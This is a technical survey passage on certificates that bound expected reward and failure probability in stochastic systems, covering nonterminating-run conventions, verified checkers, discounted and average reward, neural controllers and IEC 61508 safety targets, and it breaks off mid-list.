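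For the walker, U(x) = 1/2^x and R(x) = (3x + 1)/2^x satisfy the conditions, and h = U proves the exact probability of 1/2. Kura and colleagues know of no other method that does this in a single proof. Their prototype software cannot find this proof because it does not yet handle exponential functions. For some tasks that end with probability 1 but have an infinite E[T], the rule cannot give the exact value in one proof, but it can still prove bounds arbitrarily close to it.

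When rewards can be positive or negative, Kura and colleagues suggest splitting the total into its positive and negative parts. Suppose the robot uses electricity worth 0.2 points per step while working. A lower bound of 10 on its earnings and an upper bound of 2 on its costs together imply a net reward of at least 8. If a stuck robot keeps drawing power, the cost inequality at L becomes 0.2 + h(L) ≤ h(L), which correctly has no finite solution, because the expected cost is infinite.

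*Quantitative Bounds on Resource Usage of Probabilistic Programs* (2024) combines martingale cost analysis with an analysis of safety probabilities. It bounds expected costs and tail probabilities without requiring costs to be non-negative or their expected total to be finite.

### What a run that never ends is worth

So far, a stuck robot has kept the points it earned before getting stuck. Many verification tools instead assign infinite reward to a run that never reaches the target. Chatterjee and colleagues, whose 2025 certificates cover any finite decision process, consider both conventions but treat the infinite one as the main case because it is standard in the literature and in tool competitions.

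There is also a third possibility. When Hark and colleagues analyse the value of a variable at the end of a program, runs that never end contribute zero. If the robot's points were such a variable, only the robots that finish would count. The choice changes the answer completely:

| Value of a run that never ends | Expected reward from W | Is "at least 110" true? | Is "at most 10" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
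| Infinite | Infinite | Yes | No |
| The sum actually collected | 10 | No | Yes |
| Zero | 9 | No | Yes |

The false lower bound of 110 thus becomes correct under the infinite convention, as does a lower bound of a million. The convention makes sense if the "reward" is something to minimize, such as the time until a parcel arrives, because a parcel that never arrives should not count as a quick delivery. It is absurd for earnings, because a policy could achieve the highest possible value by getting the robot stuck. An engineer who asks a tool for a minimum expected output should check which convention it uses.

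Running time already follows the infinite convention, because every step of an endless run counts. This makes lower bounds easier to prove, and Hark and colleagues' theorem for running times does not require a termination proof. They apply it to a collector who buys random coupons until she has all N types. If x types are missing, h(x) = N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x) is a lower bound on the expected number of remaining purchases. For a collector who starts with none of 50 types, the bound is about 225.

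The theorem still requires a limit on the average change in h per step, and an example by Kura and colleagues shows why. A walker who moves down with probability 2/3 and up with probability 1/3 needs 3x steps on average to reach 0 from position x. The function 3x + 2^x − 1 also satisfies the equation for the expected number of steps, but from position 10 it gives 1,053 steps instead of 30, even though the walk ends with probability 1 and E[T] is finite. This cannot happen on a finite model, because a finite h has only finitely many values there, so it is bounded.

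### Certificates for finite models

Unlike an earlier proposal for certifying expected rewards in finite models, the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues do not require the system to reach the target with probability 1. All rewards must be non-negative. Each certificate gives every state s a value h(s), which may be infinite. Most also contain a ranking function r, which assigns each state a whole number or infinity.

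This r is a distance. In the simplest case it is zero at the target, and at every other state it must be at least one more than the smallest r among the possible next states. A finite r(s) shows only that some path leads from s to the target, which is much less than a ranking supermartingale proves.

Under the infinite convention, an upper certificate must satisfy pre_h ≤ h, and h may be finite only where r is finite. At L, the condition on r is r(L) ≥ 1 + r(L), so r(L) is infinite. Therefore h(L) must be infinite, and so must h(W), because W can lead to L. More generally, if h(s) is finite, h must also be finite at every state that can follow s. All of these states then have a path to the target, so in a finite model they are certain to reach it.

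Under the infinite convention, any finite h with pre_h ≥ h is a valid lower bound. Only an infinite value needs extra proof, namely a different ranking function showing that the system can reach a state from which it never gets to the target.

If runs keep the sum they collected, an upper certificate needs no ranking function, since the least-fixed-point argument applies directly. A lower certificate needs a list of states that count as ends, where h must be zero. A ranking function measures the distance to the nearest state that gives a reward, and any state without a finite distance must be listed. State L leads only to itself and gives no reward, so it must be listed, and h(L) = 1,000 fails the check. Listing too many states is harmless because it only lowers the bound. A second ranking function prevents infinite values from passing by accident, since infinity also solves h(W) = 1 + 0.9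 · h(W).

For the robot, the best certificates are:

| Convention | Bound | h(W) | h(L) | Role of the ranking function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Upper | Infinite | Infinite | Rules out finite values, since L has no path to the finish |
| Infinite | Lower | Infinite | Infinite | Shows that the robot can get stuck |
| Sum collected | Upper | 10 | 0 | None needed |
| Sum collected | Lower | 10 | 0 | Forces L to count as an end; a second one rules out infinity |

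Decision processes add a further difficulty, because a policy may postpone the end forever. Suppose an operator wants to minimise the cost of finishing, and at each step can either wait at no cost or finish at a cost of 100. The infinite convention assigns infinite cost to waiting forever, so the minimum is 100. But h = 0 also satisfies the equation h = min(h, 100).

To exclude this, the ranking function may use only actions consistent with h, which are those whose cost plus the expected value of h afterwards is at most h. With h = 0, waiting is the only consistent action, and it never leads to the finish, so the distance is infinite and the certificate fails. With h = 100, paying is also consistent, so the distance is finite. If runs that never finish instead keep the sum they collected, 0 is the right answer, because an operator who waits forever never pays.

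### A verified checker and its limits

Storm computes the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues. Their checker, which they verified in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, tests each certificate state by state using exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the result.

The researchers say their machine-checked proofs cover the certificates for the infinite convention. The appendix gives ordinary written proofs for the sum actually collected. With a fixed policy, an engineer can work around this limit by declaring every state with no further reward terminal, as with L. Any run that still never ends then keeps returning to states that give reward, so its collected sum is infinite too. The two conventions now agree, and the verified checker can confirm the robot's value of 10.

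Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark instances, using either exact arithmetic or a floating-point method adjusted to limit rounding errors. The upper and lower bounds had to agree to within a relative difference of one in a million. Ordinary floating-point calculation often gave invalid certificates, because a rounding error in the last digits can violate an inequality. The adjusted method rounds in the safe direction and smooths the calculation by mixing each new value with the previous one.

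The printed smoothing formula for rewards is wrong because it scales down the expected future value but not the reward. With a mixing weight of 0.05, the robot's value would converge to 10.53 instead of 10. A checker would detect this error because the lower test fails: 1 + 0.9 · 10.53 is 10.47, which is less than 10.53. Multiplying the reward by 0.95 as well corrects the formula.

Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary calculation with exact arithmetic, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with the adjusted floating-point method. Size is the main constraint:

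| Number of states | Producing a certificate | Checking it with the verified program |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100,000 | Usually under a minute | A few seconds |
| Up to about 1 million | Not stated separately | Usually under 30 seconds |
| More than 10 million | Usually exceeds the 15-minute limit | Not stated separately |

Covering a four-dimensional unit cube at the spacing Zhi and colleagues used would take 100 million grid states, which is too many. Even a grid with few enough states would require a separate proof that the finite model gives valid bounds for the continuous system.

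The verification also does not cover the software that builds the finite model from the engineer's description and reads it into the checker. The checker cannot detect errors in the description either. If the engineer left out the 1% chance of getting stuck and gave the robot a 10% chance of finishing instead, the checker would confirm an expected reward of 10 under every convention, and no certificate would show that one robot in ten never finishes its job.

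## Bounding reward in a task that has no end

A gas plant collects reward for as long as it operates, so its cumulative reward usually grows or falls without limit. The reward from the first n steps, the discounted reward or the average reward per step can take its place. Each has a certificate that resembles a reward martingale but requires no proof that the task ends. With r(s) for the expected reward in state s, the conditions for a lower bound are:

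| Quantity | Condition at every state s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the first n steps | r(s) + E[h_{k−1}(next state)] ≥ h_k(s) for k = 1 to n, with h_0 = 0 | Expected reward is at least h_n(s_0) |
| Discounted reward | r(s) + γ · E[h(next state)] ≥ h(s), with h bounded | Expected discounted reward is at least h(s_0) |
| Average reward | r(s) + E[h(next state)] ≥ g + h(s), with h bounded | Expected reward per step is at least g in the long run |

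Reversing the inequalities gives upper bounds. A terminal state needs no special treatment, because it behaves like a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward.

A plant with two states is enough to compare the three. In the normal state it earns 1 point per step and develops a fault with probability 0.01. In the faulty state it loses 10 points per step, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.2. The policy is fixed, and the plant runs forever.

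### A fixed number of steps

The function h_k estimates the reward from the k steps that remain. With no steps left, the reward is zero, and so is h_0. Suppose h_{k−1} is a valid lower bound for k − 1 steps. The expected reward over k steps is then at least r(s) + E[h_{k−1}(next state)], and the condition makes this at least h_k(s). By induction, h_n is a valid lower bound for every n. No unfinished runs are left to account for, so the proof needs no assumption about termination.

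The false certificate for the stuck robot gave the trap a value of 1,000. That is impossible here, because h_0 is zero everywhere and the robot receives no reward in the trap, so h_k can never be positive there.

For the plant, h_1 is 1 in the normal state and −10 in the faulty state. Two steps are worth 1 + 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−10) = 1.89 from the normal state and −17.8 from the faulty one. Continuing in this way gives the exact expected rewards:

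| Steps | From normal | From faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | −40.4 |
| 100 | 50.1 | −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 478.7 | 426.3 |
| 10,000 | 4,764 | 4,712 |

A plant that starts with a fault needs 105 steps to break even on average, so a guarantee for 100 steps would make it look like a bad investment. The operator should choose n to match the plant's operation, for example the time until the next overhaul or until a retrained policy replaces this one. After that, the model may no longer describe the plant. A shorter n is easier to certify but can change which option looks better, as it did for the delivery robot, whose dangerous route was ahead for the first 1,900 steps.

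Certificates loosen as n grows, because a verifier can usually confirm the inequality only up to some error. An error of δ at each step loosens the certificate by n · δ in total. Chertkov (2026) proves the same rule for continuous time in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, where a violation of at most δ per unit of time weakens the bound by exactly δ times the time remaining. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2026) gives an error bound for a neural estimate of a policy's value that includes the horizon times the largest residual, plus terms for the mismatch at the boundaries.

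*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives certificates for reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. It allows a single function used for all steps to miss its condition by a fixed amount, and subtracts that amount from the guaranteed probability once per step. A miss of 0.001 lowers the guaranteed probability by 0.1 over 100 steps and by 1 over 1,000 steps, which leaves no guarantee. For an endless run, the single function must fully satisfy its condition.

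Using a separate function for each step reduces the problem, because each function can follow the true value more closely. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) builds on this idea. However, the certificate becomes larger, since the plant needs 2n numbers instead of two. A neural certificate needs the remaining time as an extra input, which the verifier must also cover.

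Chertkov uses fixed-length certificates to judge power-grid controllers, now that AI data centres can abruptly add or drop large loads. The inequality must hold for every action a controller could take, so it gives a lower bound on any controller's cost. Simulating the deployed controller then shows how far its cost is above that bound. On a standard 118-node test grid, after a severe loss of load, a simple generator controller came within 2.8% of the bound when the noise was uniform. With uneven noise the gap was 39%, but it fell to 1.2% when Chertkov redistributed the generators' control authority in proportion to local noise. Authority here means how lightly the cost function penalises a generator's actions, so redistributing it also moves the bound.

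These percentages are estimates because Chertkov computes the limit by sampling. The sampling error tends to make the limit too high and the gap too small. A safe correction exists, but it was too loose to be useful at practical settings.

### Discounted reward

Discounting multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Suppose h satisfies the upper condition, r(s) + γ · E[h(next state)] ≤ h(s). Applying it at the first state, then at the second with weight γ, and so on for n steps gives

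E[discounted reward from the first n steps] ≤ h(s_0) − γ^n · E[h(s_n)]

If h always lies between −H and H, the last term is at most γ^n · H in size and goes to zero as n grows, so h(s_0) is an upper bound on the reward of the endless run. The lower bound follows in the same way.

If h is unbounded, it can grow fast enough to cancel the discount, and the lower bound can then be wrong. Suppose a counter goes up by one at every step and never earns any reward, so its true value is 0. The function h(k) = 1/γ^k satisfies the lower condition exactly, since γ · h(k + 1) = h(k), but it gives a lower bound of 1 at the start. Upper bounds hold however large h becomes, as with undiscounted totals, provided the rewards and h are never negative.

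With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the condition at the robot's trap becomes 0.99 · h(L) ≥ h(L), which no positive number satisfies. The false certificate sets h(L) = 1,000, so it fails because 990 is less than 1,000. With h(L) = 0, the value at W solves h(W) = 1 + 0.99 · 0.9 · h(W), which gives h(W) = 1/0.109, or about 9.17, compared with 10 without discounting.

**Discounting as a random end.** Suppose that after every step, the task continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. The system then collects the reward at step t only if the task has continued t times, which has probability γ^t. The expected total reward of this task therefore equals the expected discounted reward of the original. The new task lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 for γ = 0.99. The constant function 1/(1 − γ) is a ranking supermartingale for it, so finite termination, which is hard to prove for real tasks,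 needs no further proof here.

Tools for tasks that end can therefore handle discounted rewards. An engineer with a finite model can add the random end and use the verified checker of Chatterjee and colleagues. Their certificates require non-negative rewards, so for the plant the engineer would first add 10 points to the reward at every step. This raises the discounted value by 10/(1 − γ) = 1,000, which the engineer subtracts afterwards.

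The discounted reward and the total under the random end are equal only in expectation, so a tail bound for one cannot be used for the other. For example, a machine that earns exactly one point per step has a discounted reward of 100 on every run, but its total under the random end exceeds 100 in 37% of runs.

If an upper certificate h misses its condition by at most ε at every state, adding ε/(1 − γ) to h makes the condition hold. This adds γ · ε/(1 − γ) to the left side and ε/(1 − γ) to the right, which is larger by exactly ε. Correcting a miss of 0.05 per step raises the upper bound by 5 points when γ is 0.99 and by 50 points when γ is 0.999. A value of γ closer to 1 gives future rewards more weight but requires a more precise certificate.

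The drawback of discounting is that distant losses barely count. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so losing a million points at that step counts the same as losing about 43 now. The first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight. They last most of a working day if the controller takes one step per minute, but only about nine seconds if it takes 50 steps per second.

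The discount factor can also decide which policy looks better. If each trip's reward arrives at the end of the trip, the delivery robot's values are:

| Discount factor per step | Direct route through the crowd | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 770 | 359 |
| 0.9999 | 8,100 | 40,000 |

Both rows are correct, and a certificate could prove either. An operator who wants a discounted guarantee should therefore set γ according to how much future reward matters to the business, even if training used another value. Baumann and colleagues describe the link between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning as an open question.

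### Average reward per step

For the average, h no longer estimates a total. It records how much better or worse one starting state is than another, while g accounts for the steady income. Adding up the lower condition over n steps gives

E[reward from the first n steps] ≥ n · g + h(s_0) − E[h(s_n)]

The last two terms differ by at most the range of h, which is its largest value minus its smallest. The total is therefore at least n · g minus the range. For an upper certificate, the total is at most n · g plus the range. As n grows, the range divided by n goes to zero, so the long-run average is at least g for a lower certificate and at most g for an upper one.

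Adding a constant to h changes nothing, so let h be zero in the plant's normal state. When both conditions hold with equality, they read:

Normal: 1 + 0.01 · h(faulty) = g

Faulty: −10 + 0.8 · h(faulty) = g + h(faulty)

The solution is g = 0.476 and h(faulty) = −52.4. The second value makes sense because a repair takes five steps on average, and each of those steps earns about 10.5 points less than the long-run average.

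Over 10,000 steps, n · g is 4,762 and the range is 52.4, so the expected reward from either state is between about 4,710 and about 4,814. The same certificate covers every n, so the operator doesn't have to choose n in advance. For small n, it is looser than the step-by-step certificate. Over 10 steps from the faulty state, for example, it guarantees at least −47.6, while the exact value is −40.4.

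Rough guesses for h give valid bounds here too. With h(faulty) = −60, the lower condition holds for g = 0.4, and with h(faulty) = −50, the upper condition holds for g = 0.5. This proves that the plant earns between 0.4 and 0.5 points per step.

For a finite model, a linear-programming solver can find the best g. Glynn and Zeevi (2008), in *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes*, show that the dual of this linear program computes the long-run fraction of time spent in each state. The plant is normal 95.2% of the time and faulty 4.8% of the time. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, develop independently checkable certificates for average rewards in finite decision processes, including for requirements on several averages at once.

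An error of ε per step lowers the average reward g by ε, with no multiplier. But anything that happens only once has no effect on the average. A plant that loses a million points while starting up has the same g as one that starts without trouble, and the difference appears only in h. Anyone who accepts a guarantee on the average should therefore also ask for the range of h.

### One irreversible failure

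Suppose the plant also has a one-in-a-million chance per step, in either state, of breaking down permanently, after which it earns nothing. In the broken state, the lower condition becomes 0 + h ≥ g + h, so g can't be above zero for any choice of h. The true average is also zero. Every run eventually breaks down, after a million steps on average, and the finite reward earned before then doesn't raise the average over an endless run.

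| Quantity, from the normal state | Every fault repairable | With the one-in-a-million breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward over 10,000 steps | 4,764 | 4,741 |
| Expected discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 50.02 | 50.02 |
| Average reward per step | 0.476 | 0 |

The breakdown has a disproportionate effect on the average reward and hardly changes the discounted reward. Only the first row is informative for an operator who plans to run the plant for 10,000 steps. The finite-time form of the average certificate does not help, because with g = 0 the range of h is about 476,000 points.

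The breakdown is no longer permanent if the plant can be replaced. Suppose the operator immediately installs a new plant, at a penalty of 50,000 points. This subtracts 0.05 points per step on average, so g is about 0.426.

With two permanent outcomes, the average also depends on which one happens by chance. Suppose a breakdown leads either to a safe shutdown that earns nothing or to a leak that loses 5 points per step forever. A single g has to hold from every state, so the best provable lower bound is −5 and the best upper bound is 0. Baumann and colleagues rule this out for finite models by requiring that there be only one group of states in which the system can remain forever. The plant with a single kind of breakdown meets this condition, so its average is well defined, though still useless.

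A certificate can be more precise if g depends on the state. A lower bound stays valid as long as g(s) is never above the expected g after the next step. If the shutdown is nine times as likely as the leak, g can be −0.5 in the normal and faulty states, 0 after a shutdown and −5 during a leak.

Systems without noise have a similar problem at any point where they can stay still. *Bounds for deterministic and stochastic dynamical systems using sum-of-squares optimization* (2015) bounds averages for the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model that settles into a repeating cycle from almost any start. But a system that starts exactly at the origin stays there, so the lower bound that holds for the cycle is false at that point. One remedy is to prove the bound only for a region from which the system is known to reach the cycle. Another is to add noise, which pushes the system off the origin,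 and then shrink the noise to zero. With these methods, the upper and lower bounds came within 1% of the true average. *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* (2017) proves that, for differential equations, such functions can bring an upper bound as close as desired to the largest possible average.

### States without a limit

A queue can become arbitrarily long, and the natural h for it is then unbounded. *A Numerical Truncation Approximation with A Posteriori Error Bounds* (2024) contains an example that translates into short steps as follows. A job arrives with probability 0.2. If there are any jobs in the system, one leaves with probability 0.5. The cost per step is the number of jobs, x. The function h(x) = (x² + x)/0.6 satisfies

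x + E[h(next state)] = 2/3 + h(x)

for every x, and the long-run average is indeed two thirds of a job.

Now suppose all costs are zero, and a function of the number of jobs takes the values 0, 5, 22.5, 71.25 and so on, growing roughly 2.5-fold with each additional job. Its expected value rises by exactly 1 at every step, so it satisfies the lower condition with g = 1. This would imply an average cost of at least 1 per step, although the true cost is 0. The long-run probability of x jobs shrinks like 0.4^x while the function grows like 2.5^x, so very long, rare queues contribute as much to the function's average as short ones. Glynn and Zeevi use a function of this kind to show why unbounded states need extra conditions.

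Their conditions for costs that are never negative are different for the two directions:

- For an upper bound on the average cost, h only has to be non-negative.
- For a lower bound, h has to be non-negative and there must be a second non-negative function k with E[k(next state)] ≤ k − h + c, for some constant c. This proves that h itself has a finite long-run average.

For the queue, k(x) = 2x³ with c = 64 confirms the lower bound of two thirds. No k exists for the false certificate, because the certificate's average is infinite. In continuous time, transitions can keep getting faster as the queue grows, so even a finite average of h is not enough. Glynn and Zeevi require k to fall more steeply wherever the process is fast.

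Inequalities of this kind are called drift conditions. They require a function of the state to fall on average when the state is far out, and allow it to rise by a limited amount elsewhere. The required fall keeps the system from drifting away. A ranking supermartingale is the special case where the function has to fall on average until the task ends.

The finite-time form survives for upper bounds on cost: over n steps, the expected cost is at most n · g + h(s_0). A queue that starts with 10 jobs has h = 183, so its expected cost over 1,000 steps is at most 667 + 183 = 850. When nobody knows the exact h, Glynn, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Computable Bounds on the Solution to Poisson's Equation for General Harris Chains*, show how to derive explicit limits on it from drift conditions. (Poisson's equation is the average-reward condition with an equals sign.)

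A good guess at h can replace a lot of computation. Consider the time a customer waits before being served. Let Z be one customer's service time minus the time until the next arrival. The next customer then waits for the present wait plus Z, or not at all if that is negative. With h(x) = x², expanding the square gives

2 · |E[Z]| · x + E[h(next state)] ≤ h(x) + E[Z²]

as long as E[Z] is negative. Dividing by 2 · |E[Z]| shows that the average wait is at most E[Z²]/(2 · |E[Z]|), a classical result known as Kingman's bound. Glynn and Zeevi also derive a lower bound, which counts only positive values of Z in the numerator. Suppose a customer arrives every 4 minutes and service takes either 1 or 5 minutes with equal probability. Z is then −3 or 1, and the two bounds are 0.25 and 2.5 minutes. The exact average is 1.19.

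Glynn and Zeevi also certify a control policy this way. One server handles several classes of customers and always serves the longest queue. Using a quadratic h, they prove that the longest queue averages at most ρ/(1 − ρ) customers, where ρ is the fraction of the server's capacity that customers need. At 80% load the bound is 4 customers, however many classes there are. The proof needs no grid, but somebody had to find h by hand, and the policy is a simple rule.

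### Verified bounds for neural policies

Few results from 2025 and 2026 verify any of these quantities for a neural policy. The clearest one for discounted reward is in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026), which uses a quadratic certificate for linear systems. The method relies on the fact that common activation functions stay between two straight lines, rather than passing intervals through the network. For example, the output of a leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 on the negative side always lies between half the input and the whole input. If the certificate's inequality holds for every function between those lines, it holds for the actual network. A solver can check this as a single matrix inequality, without a grid.

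The worked example is a system with one state variable, x, which grows by 20% per step unless the controller intervenes. The cost per step is x² + 0.05 · u², where u is the control input, and the discount factor is 0.98. For a network with two hidden units, the discounted cost is certified to be at most 1.3006 · x_0² from any starting value x_0. The exact cost is 1.0744 · x_0². The bound is 21% too high because the certificate also covers every other function between the two lines.

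The system has no random disturbances after the start, but the rule for errors extends the result to systems that have them. Adding independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to each step raises the expected value of the certificate by 1.3006 · σ². The bound then grows by 0.98 · 1.3006 · σ²/(1 − 0.98), which is 0.64 for σ = 0.1.

The example is tiny, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui set its weights by hand. Their method also works less well when the control input is limited. In another of their examples, x grows by 50% per step and u has to stay between −1 and 1. Starting from x = 3, x rises to 3.5 and then 4.25 even under the strongest correction, so no certificate can hold for all states. For starting values between −1 and 1, they calculate the cost of a small neural controller directly. With a discount factor of 0.98, its average cost is 0.361, while every linear controller, even one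 with memory, has an average cost of at least 0.415. For a system with two state variables and the same limit on u, they report only a simulated cost and label it as such.

An undiscounted total can also be finite if the system settles at a point where the cost is zero. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2026) trains a network V to approximate the lowest achievable total cost and derives a controller from it. If a verifier confirms that V satisfies its equation up to a fraction ε of the running cost, the controller's total cost is at most V/(1 − ε). With an error of 10%, the total is at most about 11% above V, however long the run. The error must shrink with the cost near the resting point, since a constant error would add up without limit. Steady noise would rule out this approach, because the system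 would never settle completely.

No comparable verified bound on the *average* reward of a neural policy seems to exist. The proof rules that Abate surveys for neural certificates cover termination, safety, repeated visits to a region and more general requirements over time, but not discounted or average reward. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on a discounted value over a grid, but these bounds apply to the best available control inputs, not to a given network.

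Several papers use similar vocabulary but do not bound the expected reward of a particular trained policy. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) shows that the best value achievable with neural policies approaches the true optimum along a sequence of suitable networks. The theorem concerns the best possible parameters for each network, which training may not find. *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes a drift condition so that average costs and Poisson's equation make sense on infinite state spaces. This supports the learning method but does not give a numerical bound on the trained policy's performance.

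*Deep Learning for Markov Chains* (Qu, Blanchet and Glynn, 2025) comes closer. It trains networks to solve the equations for discounted and average reward, including on unbounded state spaces. For discounted reward, it proves how fast the mean squared error shrinks with the number of samples. If the true solution is about as smooth as a function with bounded slope, halving this error takes roughly 8 times as many samples with 4 state variables and 128 times as many with 12. The mean squared error can be small even when the error is large in a rarely sampled region, but a certificate has to hold everywhere. The trained network is therefore a good candidate for h, but a verifier would still have to find its largest violation of the certificate's conditions.

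The training loop of Zhi and colleagues could serve as that verifier with small changes. For discounted reward, it would multiply the expected next value by γ, and for average reward, it would train g together with h. In both cases it could omit the proof of finite termination, but it would still need the margin for states between grid points. A margin of 0.2 per step, as in the earlier example, shifts the bound on the average reward by 0.2 and the bound on a discounted reward with γ = 0.99 by 20.

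This is still far from practical for CartPole. Discounting limits the reward of a policy that balances the pole forever to 100, so the infinite run is no longer an obstacle. But a lower certificate close to that value is as steep as one for an undiscounted 100 points, so the margin on Zhi and colleagues' initial grid is again about 19 points per step. Dividing by 1 − γ gives about 1,900 points.

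## Bounding the chance of failure or success over a long run

A one-in-a-million chance per step of a permanent breakdown cut the gas plant's average reward to zero and left its discounted reward unchanged. Neither figure measures the plant's chance of surviving the next 10,000 steps, which is 99%. When a failure is irreversible, it is often better to guarantee this probability than the expected reward. The designers also don't have to choose a penalty for the failure, which enough good output could outweigh.

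A probability bound also suits requirements to keep returning to a good state, such as having the robot keep visiting two offices. Each run either meets such a requirement or does not, so the natural guarantee is a minimum probability of meeting it.

### Constant risk

Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the system fails with probability at least p > 0. The chance of surviving n steps is then at most (1 − p)^n. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so failure is certain in an endless run.

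Let p be exactly one in a million, for a controller that takes 10 steps per second:

| Running time | Steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 3.5% |
| 1 day | 864,000 | 58% |
| 1 week | 6,048,000 | 99.8% |

The mean time to failure is a million steps, or about 28 hours.

A system can survive forever only if its risk of failure at each step shrinks fast enough. If the chance of failure is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the system has an even chance of never failing. In practice, the system has to finish its task, settle where no disturbance can dislodge it, or keep moving further from danger.

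Gaussian noise has no maximum size. If it acts on the motion of a vehicle that must stay inside a bounded area, then at each step the noise has at least some fixed positive probability of pushing the vehicle out, wherever the vehicle is in the area. No policy can then keep the vehicle inside forever. If the noise has a limited range, a good policy may be able to keep it inside.

### A bound for a fixed number of steps

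An operator who needs the system for only n steps can use a function B on states that meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- At every safe state s, the expected value of B after the next step is at most B(s) + c.

The bound is then

P(failure within n steps) ≤ B(s_0) + c · n

To prove this, we freeze each run when it first enters an unsafe state and average B over all runs at step n. This average rises by at most c per step, so it is at most B(s_0) + c · n. B is at least 1 for the failed runs and at least 0 for the others, so the average is also at least the fraction of runs that failed.

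For the controller with constant risk, B = 0 before a failure and c = p satisfy the conditions. The bound on the chance of failure is 3.6% for one hour, close to the exact 3.5%, but 86% for one day, when the exact chance is 58%. After 28 hours, the bound exceeds 100%.

The function B is more useful when some states are more dangerous than others. The plant from the previous section develops a fault with probability 0.01 per step, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.2. Suppose it can explode only during a fault, with probability 0.001 per step. A check that assumed the worst state at every step would give a useless bound of 100% after 1,000 steps. Now let B be 0 in the normal state, 0.00474 in the faulty state and 1 after an explosion:

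Normal: 0.01 · 0.00474 = 0 + 0.0000474

Faulty: 0.001 · 1 + 0.799 · 0.00474 = 0.00474 + 0.0000474

Both lines hold with c = 0.0000474, so the probability of an explosion within 1,000 steps, starting from the normal state, is at most 4.7%. The exact value is 4.6%. This is the same certificate as for average reward, with explosions in place of rewards.

### A bound for unlimited time

If c is zero, the bound is B(s_0) for every n, so it also covers an endless run. In the example of the robot that may get stuck, the stuck state counts as unsafe, and B is 1 there, 0.1 while the robot works, and 0 once it has finished. After a step from the working state, the expected value of B is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.1, so B does not rise on average. The probability of ever getting stuck is therefore at most 10%, and in this case the bound equals the true probability.

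The robot escapes the danger by finishing, while the random walker, who moves away from 0 with probability 2/3, escapes by drifting further from 0. For the walker, B(x) = 1/2^x works with c = 0, so the chance of ever reaching 0 from position 10 is at most one in 1,024.

The exact probability of ever failing always satisfies the conditions with c = 0, so a bound below 100% exists whenever failure is not certain, although it may be hard to find. If failure is certain, every valid B has B(s_0) ≥ 1, so training cannot produce a bound below 100%.

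### Targets per hour and per demand

Safety engineers have long had to set failure limits for equipment that runs for years. The main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets targets in two different units. For equipment that acts only occasionally, the target is an average probability of dangerous failure per demand. For frequent or continuous use, it is an average number of dangerous failures per hour. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter from Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, puts the dividing line at one demand per year and lists the targets for the four safety integrity levels:

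| Level | Occasional use: failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 10^(−5) to 10^(−4) | 10^(−9) to 10^(−8) |
| 3 | 10^(−4) to 10^(−3) | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) |
| 2 | 10^(−3) to 10^(−2) | 10^(−7) to 10^(−6) |
| 1 | 10^(−2) to 10^(−1) | 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) |

The units differ because the two kinds of equipment cause harm in different ways. An emergency shutdown valve can break without anyone noticing, and this matters only if an emergency comes before the next test. Suppose such a valve has two hidden failures per million hours and engineers test it once a year. A failure then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the valve is out of order about 0.9% of the time, which falls in level 2. For equipment in continuous use, almost every failure leads to a hazard at once, and the same failure rate reaches only level 1.

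A policy that steers a vehicle ten times per second is in continuous use. If its chance of failure is one in a million per step, it fails 0.036 times per hour, which is 3,600 times the upper limit for level 1. To reach level 1, it must fail fewer than about 3 times in 10 billion steps. If an engineer proves this with a mission-time bound, c must be that small even after including any error the verifier makes at each step.

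The standard also requires more than meeting numerical targets. A network that steers into an obstacle because of a flaw in its training has a systematic fault, meaning one that only a design change can remove. According to IEC, the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. A manufacturer may therefore treat the target as met if the product satisfies all of the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling such faults.

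The third edition of the IEC standard (2026), on which voting closed on 13 November, clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it covers one class of AI software directly and a second class only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes a third class of algorithms, although safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs them.

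### Reaching a target without failing

Many tasks combine safety with a goal, such as reaching a destination without leaving the lane. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this, the reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove a success probability of at least p, a continuous function V must satisfy four conditions:

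- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
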